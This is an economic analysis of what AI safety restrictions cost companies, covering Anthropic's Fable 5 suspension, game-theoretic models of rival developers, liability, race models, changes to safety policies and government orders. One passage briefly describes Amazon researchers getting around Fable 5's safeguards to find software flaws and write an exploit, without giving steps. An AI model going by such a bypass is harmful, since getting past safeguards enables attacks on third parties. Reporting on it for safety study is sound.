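Customers lost all access to Anthropic's two strongest models for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on what restriction costs. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it withdrew both under a US government directive, according to Vonk (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache*. The government had learned of a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards and then imposed export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners.

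The models were back by 1 July, so the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Customers' reactions suggest that restricting a model can damage trust in both its availability and its quality. Vonk, who had tried Fable 5 on real work, wrote that after the suspension the question was no longer what the model could do but "whether you dared build on it". A business that spends months designing its software around one model has good reason to worry that it could disappear overnight. After the model returned, many users insisted that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, outside testers found that the model was the same, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

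Anthropic's revenue kept growing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which relies on company statements and official documents, puts the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. Third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion corresponds to $68 billion a year, roughly 45% more than the May rate.

Despite that growth, the suspension may have cost Anthropic money, because revenue might have risen further without it. At the May rate, Anthropic earned about $2.4 billion every 19 days. If we guess that Fable 5 would have added 5% to that in its first weeks, the suspension cost about $120 million. A loss of that size would be too small to see in quarterly figures, which also reflect many other changes.

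The suspension is weak evidence about what a voluntary restriction would cost. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. For the first 11 days, many subscribers would have had Fable 5 at no extra charge, so withdrawing it from them cost Anthropic little immediate revenue and saved computing power.

Customers may also react differently to a government order than to a company's own decision. They might forgive a supplier that had no choice, but expect a company that restricts its model voluntarily to do so again. Or they might find the order more alarming, because Anthropic couldn't promise to prevent another one. The suspension also affected every customer, whereas a targeted safeguard interrupts only a few, but indefinitely.

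The Fable case is better evidence that inadequate safeguards can cost a company sales. A flaw in the model's protection led the government to intervene, and Anthropic got the model back on the market with a stronger classifier. If a better classifier at launch would have prevented the intervention, launching without one cost Anthropic money.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its share-sale filing public on 26 October 2026. About 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that its safeguards "are incomplete", that people had already got around some of them, and that its most capable models could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. An accident or a successful attack could therefore damage the company's reputation and sales.

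Anthropic also told investors that safety choices can drive customers away. Mowshowitz notes that the company discusses the problems with Fable's data retention. It also describes a dispute with the Pentagon, which began after Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned, Nolan reports, that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protections in their contracts. The refusal concerned permitted uses rather than a dangerous skill, but it shows that a restriction can affect sales to customers it doesn't apply to.

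These warnings show that Anthropic sees a commercial risk, but not how large it is, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves. Mowshowitz thinks the company understated both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay real costs for safety, in order to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

Ordinary shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic loosen its restrictions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that has no financial stake in the company and generally has the authority to choose a majority of its board. A company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This makes it easier for Anthropic to accept a cost that investors dislike, but the founders may not want to, and they still need investors to buy the shares.

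### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's growth slowed in the first full quarter after Fable 5's launch. Fortune reported in November that revenue had grown by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, compared with about 144% from the first to the second. Larger companies usually grow by a smaller percentage, but these rates imply that the increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion.

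Mowshowitz lists several possible reasons:

- Fable's data-retention rule put some customers off.
- People disliked the models Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.
- Customers may use less AI in the summer.

The timing fits the retention rule fairly well, since the rule applied in July and August and Anthropic relaxed it in September. But the difference between the two quarterly increases is about $1.4 billion, or 8% of third-quarter revenue. That is a lot to attribute to a rule that covered only the strongest models and only customers with zero-retention agreements, most of whom could have kept using Opus.

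The other explanations have gaps as well. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were already on sale in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. OpenAI was still preparing to release Astra at the start of September, so Astra could have drawn customers away for at most the last month of the third quarter. Seasonality is hard to judge because the business's rapid growth could easily have hidden a summer lull in earlier years. A shortage of computing power could also have limited sales regardless of demand.

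Mowshowitz expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter, but a recovery wouldn't settle the question either. On the day Anthropic relaxed the retention rule, it also released a stronger model, made its safeguards more precise and cut the cost of typical work by an estimated 25%. Any of these changes could bring customers back. To separate their effects, someone would need to compare customers who had zero-retention agreements with similar customers who did not, using sales records that only Anthropic and its cloud partners have.

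### When restriction brings in sales

Restrictions may also increase a company's sales. In the worked example, the resulting trust or publicity would have to raise revenue by about 9% in the first year, and about 4.5% in later years, to cover the cost of the restrictions. A company might achieve this if customers considered it much safer than its rivals.

Critics think the real purpose of withholding a model is publicity. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, and two months later it sold the public a safeguarded model of the same class. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for people who see such announcements as scaremongering to promote the product. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) called withholding the model unusual for a company preparing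 to sell shares, but said it could benefit the company in the long run.

Some of the evidence fits this view. Anthropic's run rate rose from over $30 billion to $47 billion during the spring, while the company was withholding its best model, Mythos, from most customers. The announcement publicized the model's remarkable hacking skills and may have led some potential buyers to try the models they could buy. But the growth could also have come from existing products such as Anthropic's coding agents, and nobody knows how much faster sales would have risen if Mythos had been available to everyone.

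Prices give mixed evidence that customers will pay more for a model because access to it is scarce. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much per token as Fable 5, and Forrester called it the most expensive major model. Some of that price may reflect the cost of running it, and many of its users were using free credits. Anthropic priced the restricted Mythos 5 no higher than Fable 5, so either scarcity alone is not worth much or Anthropic passed up an easy chance to charge for it.

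Buyers seem to value some kinds of safety. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards said the system let their firm use AI in sensitive areas where it couldn't before. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and they were praising control over their own data. Their praise doesn't show that they would pay more to a company that is better at stopping strangers from making weapons, since that protects the public as a whole rather than the buyer.

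Investors have not clearly rewarded strictness either. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic's valuation kept rising as its safety commitments loosened. SaferAI, an organisation that grades how AI developers manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development under certain conditions, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Rapid revenue growth could have outweighed any disappointment about safety, but if investors had highly valued the stricter commitments, Anthropic's valuation should have shown some sign of it.

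The strongest commercial argument for safeguards is that they may allow a company to sell a model it would otherwise withhold. The formula compares a restricted model with the same model sold without restrictions, but selling it that way may not be a realistic option. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 largely because it had become more confident in its safeguards. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model for a small group of partners, the classifiers made nearly all of Fable's revenue possible, including the revenue from sessions that fell back to Opus.

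## How rivals raise the price of restraint

In the earlier example, a company that earns $10 billion a year from a model lost between $40 million and $600 million, depending on how many of the customers who need restricted work left. How many leave is largely determined by what other companies sell. If nobody else offers the work, the loss may be close to $40 million, but if a rival sells the same skill without limits, it could reach $600 million.

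The rival also reduces the safety that the company gets for its money, because attackers can switch suppliers too. Suppose the restriction turns away 1,000 would-be attackers a year. If they have no other supplier, the company pays $40 million to stop all 1,000, or $40,000 each. If 900 of them can use the rival's model instead, it pays $600 million to stop 100, or $6 million each. These numbers are invented, but the rival raises the cost per attacker stopped both by making the restriction more expensive and by reducing the number of attackers it stops.

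A less careful rival may also have lower costs. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% more computing power. If that applied to all of a model's work, a rival that skipped the monitoring could do the same work with a sixth less computing power and charge less.

### A game between two companies

Two companies each have a model with a dangerous skill, and each has to decide whether to restrict it. If both restrict it, each earns, say, $10 billion a year. If only one does, it earns $6 billion, and its rival takes many of its customers and earns $13 billion. If neither does, they compete harder and each earns $9 billion.

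Each company that sells without limits also causes expected harm of 15. It bears a share x of that harm through lawsuits, lost business or its directors' concern for the public. The table shows one company's net payoff.

| | Rival restricts | Rival sells without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Company restricts | 10 | 6 |
| Company sells without limits | 13 − 15x | 9 − 15x |

Whatever the rival does, selling without limits brings in 3 more and adds 15x in costs, so it is the better choice when x is below one fifth, and restricting is better when x is above one fifth.

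At x = 0.1, both companies sell without limits and end up with 7.5 each, instead of the 10 each they would have had if both had restricted. The public bears 27 of the 30 in expected harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company's best choice leaves both worse off.

The threshold is the extra profit divided by the harm, so if the harm doubled to 30, a company would restrict once it bore a tenth of it. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its share of the harm also tends to shrink as the harm grows. The lower threshold therefore may not make companies more likely to restrict the most dangerous capabilities.

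### Liability, insurance and regulation

Courts can raise x by making companies pay for the damage they cause. This should work well for ordinary accidents, which a large company can afford to compensate, but it works badly for catastrophes that cause more damage than the company is worth. In the earlier example, a $500 billion company causes $10 trillion of damage, so its owners bear at most 5% of the loss, however strict the law is. A company with x = 0.05 sells without limits.

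If the law required insurance, a policy that covered a quarter of the expected harm would cost at least 3.75 a year, which is more than the 3 a company gains by selling without limits. But insurers would have to be able to pay a quarter of $10 trillion, and Anthropic has warned investors that the industry may not have that capacity. They would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. A government could charge a similar fee instead, but it would need the same estimate to set the amount.

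If a regulator can detect violations, any penalty above 3 for selling without limits makes restriction the better choice, even for a company that bears none of the damage. The regulator doesn't need to estimate the harm to set this penalty.

If the rules apply to only one of the two companies, that company earns 6, its rival earns 13, and half the harm remains. If they apply to both, each earns 10, compared with 9 in an unrestricted market. A company can therefore sincerely support a rule for everyone while refusing to follow it alone.

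### When attackers can switch suppliers

In the game, every unrestricted company adds the same amount of harm. But if attackers can easily switch between companies, the second company to sell a skill adds much less harm than the first, for example 3 instead of 15.

At x = 0.3, a company whose rival restricts does better to restrict too, getting 10 instead of 8.5. If the rival sells without limits, the company gets 8.1 by doing the same and 6 by restricting. So the companies may end up both restricting or both selling without limits, depending on what each expects the other to do, and neither would want to change course alone. A believable promise to restrict if the rival does could be enough to get both to restrict, whereas in the original game, with x below one fifth, both companies would break such a promise.

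Liability also becomes harder to apply. If each company pays only for harm that would not have happened without it, the second company can argue that attackers would have used the first company's model anyway. It would then owe 3x, which never exceeds its extra profit. If a court instead divided the total harm of 18 equally, each company would owe 9x, and a company facing an unrestricted rival would restrict once x exceeded one third.

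### Models of AI races and markets

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

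Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − L, and a win is then worth at most s − L to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It has no reason to cut corners as long as

s − L ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ L/e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of L/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. With complete enmity and a lead of only 0.1, the chance is 90%.

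Adding more teams can also increase the danger. More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that such knowledge can raise or lower the danger. In their model, rivals can be more careful if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but have more reason to cut corners if they discover that they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting.

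Trager and other co-authors have also modelled developers who choose both how capable and how safe to make a system. In that model, better safety methods don't always make the result safer, because competing developers may use the improvement to increase performance.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a more favourable view of competition by studying a different kind of harm. In the paper's model, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training and negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can then add their own safety training before they compete for customers. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake.

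When the supplier does little safety training, each agency brings the total up to

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here k is the amount of safety data, b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β is how quickly those costs fall as data is added. A is how sensitive the agency's profit is to its costs, and λ is the price of data. When β = 1, an agency with four times the reducible accident costs uses twice as much safety data.

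A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from other agencies. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it recovers only part of the agencies' gain through its fees. In Tsoy's model, competing suppliers and open-weight models lower those fees but don't change the amount of safety investment.

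Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the agencies to the supplier achieves nothing, because the supplier passes the cost back through higher fees. New liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it mainly lowers everyone's profits, which can reduce investment. Minimum safety standards raise investment, but very strict ones may drive the supplier out of the market.

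These conclusions differ from those of the race models largely because the models make different assumptions about who bears the harm from an accident and what a developer gives up for safety. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the model less useful. The agency bears the losses from its chatbot's mistakes, so competition encourages care. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a cautious team can lose the race, and a team that hates its rival regards losing to it as being as bad as a disaster. Such a team takes the risk even if it would suffer all the harm itself, so liability would do little to deter it.

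Tsoy's model is a reasonable guide to everyday errors that annoy paying customers. The two-company game better describes the sale of hacking or biology skills, where third parties bear most of the harm. The race model may fit AI research automation best, since Anthropic has told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets its models to improve themselves. But customers currently spread their spending over several AI companies, and no company has yet won the whole market with a small lead.

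### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the company couldn't introduce those measures in time, it would have to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

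*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces how an exception in the old commitment grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

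Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the overall risk depends on every developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

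Anthropic also had practical reasons for changing its policy. It found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the strongest protections. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

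Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publish regular risk reports, even if no other company does. It now only recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model. Three further commitments depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

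| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed to do so |
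| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments don't require Anthropic to delay anything if the race is close and one competitor is careless or secretive. In the race models, the danger is greatest when the race is close. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but outsiders can't easily hold it to that.

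Anthropic faces some checks on how it uses this freedom. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it, its board and its independent trust must approve the decision. It must also publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to seek regulation.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a worrying risk report won't have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

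They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought a pause was very likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. If Anthropic had kept the old exception, it would also have been tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

The two-company game partly supports both sides. An unconditional promise to restrict lets the rival earn 13, so it gives the rival no incentive to do the same. A conditional promise can help, but only if companies can see one another's safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports let its rivals see its safeguards. In March 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that published its reasoning in the same structured way.

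### OpenAI's provision for less careful rivals

OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. The company must:

- rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
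- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's

The best defence of this provision is that a restriction achieves little once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere, yet it still limits honest customers. Because the provision requires public acknowledgement, the company would also clearly breach its own rules if it loosened its restrictions without saying so. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this provision.

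One weakness of the provision is that it lets the least careful company influence every other company's safeguards. If one developer drops its safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own to a level slightly above that developer's. A third company with a similar rule can then point to both of them. Each company can truthfully say that it adds little to the overall risk, because earlier releases already created most of it. The provision also doesn't require OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards when a rival does better. Anthropic's third conditional commitment does require this of Anthropic, but only when the improvement is affordable.

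OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met all four conditions. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the provision may not last in this form.

### How much time one company can buy

A company's restriction on an AI skill stops protecting the public once anyone can download an equally capable model. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models take a little over half a year to catch up in hacking. If no closed rival sells the skill sooner, one company's restriction therefore protects the public for about 28 weeks.

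Closed rivals could shorten the time before attackers get similar skill. On Epoch AI's measure of exploitation, GPT-5.5 was only about four months of progress behind Mythos Preview. If OpenAI had sold GPT-5.5 without safeguards, attackers might have had most of Mythos Preview's skill well before an open-weight model offered it.

Other factors could lengthen the delay. Open-weight developers can train their models on a closed model's answers, and a restriction gives them fewer answers to use. Moonshot also removed some hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and other open-weight developers may do the same. Even after a capable model is public, a criminal needs powerful computers to run it.

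A company that restricts each new model keeps attackers about half a year behind the frontier for as long as the lag lasts. How much that helps depends on what defenders do with the time. In 28 weeks at their 2026 pace, open-source maintainers would fix around 640 flaws but receive about 4,200 new reports from Anthropic. Companies that can patch their own software quickly would benefit much more.

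Half a year is less valuable in biology, since even the first COVID-19 vaccines took longer than that. The lag may also differ there, because Epoch AI's estimate covers only cybersecurity.

The restriction also becomes less cost-effective over time. If it costs $445 million a year, 28 weeks cost about $240 million. After an equally capable open-weight model appears, each further month still costs about $37 million but protects far fewer people. A company could limit the loss by loosening restrictions on older capabilities as open models catch up, while keeping restrictions on its models' newest capabilities.

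### Proposals to slow down together

AI companies have increasingly said that they would accept limits if their rivals did too. In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause, provided that several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) thought such an agreement unlikely while three of the main developers were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had said in February that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company alone stopped training models.

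Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He also said that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably.

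*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) divides the principles into five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

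OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grew.

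OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one sign that a model has reached a limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company hasn't said where the first limit would be or what evidence would satisfy the check. Perplexity is an indirect measure of danger, since two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in hacking skill. If the race models are right, publishing perplexity scores could also encourage companies that discover they are nearly tied to cut corners.

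The companies' motives deserve scrutiny. In the two-company game, an agreement to restrict raises each company's earnings from 9 to 10, much as a cartel would. Nolan notes that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" meant to slow its rivals, which the company denies. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Still, a measure that is profitable for the companies can also be good for the public. In the game, joint restriction also cuts the expected harm from 30 to zero.

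An agreement would have to survive the temptation to cheat. Suppose a company that bears none of the harm secretly breaks the agreement. It gains 3 a year until its rival notices and responds. After that, each earns 9 a year instead of 10, so the cheat loses 1 a year. If the rival notices after one quarter, the cheat has gained 0.75, which the next nine months of losses cancel. If the rival takes a year to notice, the cheat has gained 3, which takes three years of losses to cancel. Fast detection therefore matters more than harsh language, which is a strong argument for placing outside evaluators inside the companies. But the threat of later losses won't deter a company that expects a few months of secret progress to put it permanently ahead, as it might with AI that builds its own successors.

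Developers outside the agreement limit how long it can last. If the leaders halved their rate of progress while open-weight developers half a year behind continued at full speed, the outsiders would catch up in about 13 months. They might take longer in practice, because they learn partly from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. Even so, a slowdown by American companies would probably need Chinese developers to join or a much larger lead at the start.

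## What companies have done when safety and sales conflicted

A company worried about a new model has more options than releasing or scrapping it. The table ranks them roughly from most to least costly, with decisions from 2026.

| Choice | What the company gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Progress on later models and the sales they would bring | OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks |
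| Delay a release | Sales until the launch | OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release |
| Withhold a model | General sales, with no date for starting them | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale |
| Sell only to vetted buyers | Sales to everyone else | OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders |
| Sell with limits | Some of the restricted work | Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI launched Astra |
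| Loosen the limits | A smaller part of that work | Anthropic narrowed Fable's safeguards in August and September |
| Release in full | Nothing | Moonshot came closest by publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's files, after removing some hacking material from its training |

The ranking holds only if each choice lasts the same amount of time. A two-week pause in training that delays a product worth $6 billion a year by two weeks costs about $230 million, while withholding the same product for nine weeks costs about $1 billion.

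### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, for defensive security work. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

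Anthropic said it restricted the model because of the model's hacking skill and wanted to give defenders a head start. It presented the restriction as temporary from the beginning, saying it eventually hoped to offer models of this class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

According to LLM Stats, a site that tracks AI models, Anthropic said it made the decision because it was concerned about offensive hacking, not because its Responsible Scaling Policy required it. That is plausible, because the policy has no threshold for hacking.

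Critics suggested other motives. Nolan quotes Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, who shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but thought the company probably also lacked the chips to offer such a large model to everyone. Paulo Shakarian, a professor at Syracuse University, thought the project was responsible but also good for Anthropic's brand, because it "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

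Some evidence suggests that limited computing capacity influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Two months later, Anthropic sold a model of the same class for less than half the price, which suggests such models had become cheaper to run, and even then it expected to run short of capacity. But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic chose customers by the work they did. When capacity was tight in June, it let anyone who paid by the token use Fable 5 and limited only flat-rate subscribers. It could have rationed Mythos Preview by price in the same way. The shortage probably reduced the sales Anthropic gave up by withholding the model, because it could not have served every customer anyway.

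Altman's criticism is weak evidence, because he runs Anthropic's main rival and his company soon did something similar. Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) reported that by the end of April, OpenAI was preparing to offer its own hacking model only to approved users. OpenAI might have restricted access because the danger was real, because the publicity had worked for Anthropic, or for both reasons. Anthropic could also have been motivated by both danger and publicity.

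Selling only to vetted buyers also gives an AI company influence that a general release would not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm that can't get the best model may lose business to one that can, so security firms have a reason to stay on good terms with the AI companies, whether or not the restriction improves safety.

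### From withholding to general sale in nine weeks

On 28 May, Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release models with Mythos-level hacking skills to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June it gave 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June.

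Anthropic's statements in these two weeks are hard to reconcile. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which announced the 150 new organisations, that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other AI developers "have yet to develop". A week later, it described Fable 5's safeguards as robust enough for a general release. The last tests may have finished in between, but Anthropic listed its tests without giving a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell which result changed its mind.

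In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Wanting to sell the model probably helped safety in this case, because the company couldn't earn much from its best model until it had a way to limit misuse.

The same wish influenced when Anthropic considered the safeguards good enough. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks called the release partly competitive, because being first to market with such a model matters. In biology, Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It instead blocked nearly all biology, which mostly burdened biologists and let Anthropic start selling to everyone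 else immediately.

### Government orders and requests

In 2026, the US government forced the most complete loss of sales by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. The order covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an unnamed administration official who said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If so, Anthropic chose to sell a model over a government's security objection. But this is one official's account, and it doesn't make clear whether the request came before or after the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the directive a misunderstanding.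 It says the government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and had since given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around them.

Amazon researchers had discovered the technique. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the exploitation task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the suspension prevented very little harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but anyone with access to those eight models and the Amazon report could check it. The new classifier that helped end the suspension flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

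The terms for lifting the controls may matter more than the suspension. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that it was still unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to meet these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models that significantly advance skills relevant to national security.

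In late June, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, the Trump administration asked it to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback. The company called its cooperation voluntary but did not want the process to become the "long-term default".

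OpenAI's restriction on releasing GPT-5.6 may not have been voluntary. According to Tom's Hardware, sources said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. Anthropic's two best models had been offline for two weeks by then, so Altman knew what might happen if he refused. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below its Critical threshold for hacking, so its own framework did not require the restriction the government imposed.

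Before the Sol preview, OpenAI had used 700,000 hours of GPU time to attack its own safeguards. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $2.1 million, while a week's delay costs $115 million in the earlier worked example. The computing time for extra tests is therefore cheap compared with a delay. Caution could cost much less if governments and outside evaluators got access early enough to run their tests without holding up the launch.

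A company can't plan for a government review without knowing the rules. President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before a wider release, but agencies had not yet worked out the details. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime". Critics also worried that the government could favour some companies, since it had published no criteria and offered no appeal. Unclear rules can also weaken the incentive to invest in safeguards, because a company can't be sure that a better classifier will get its model approved.

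### OpenAI's pause in training

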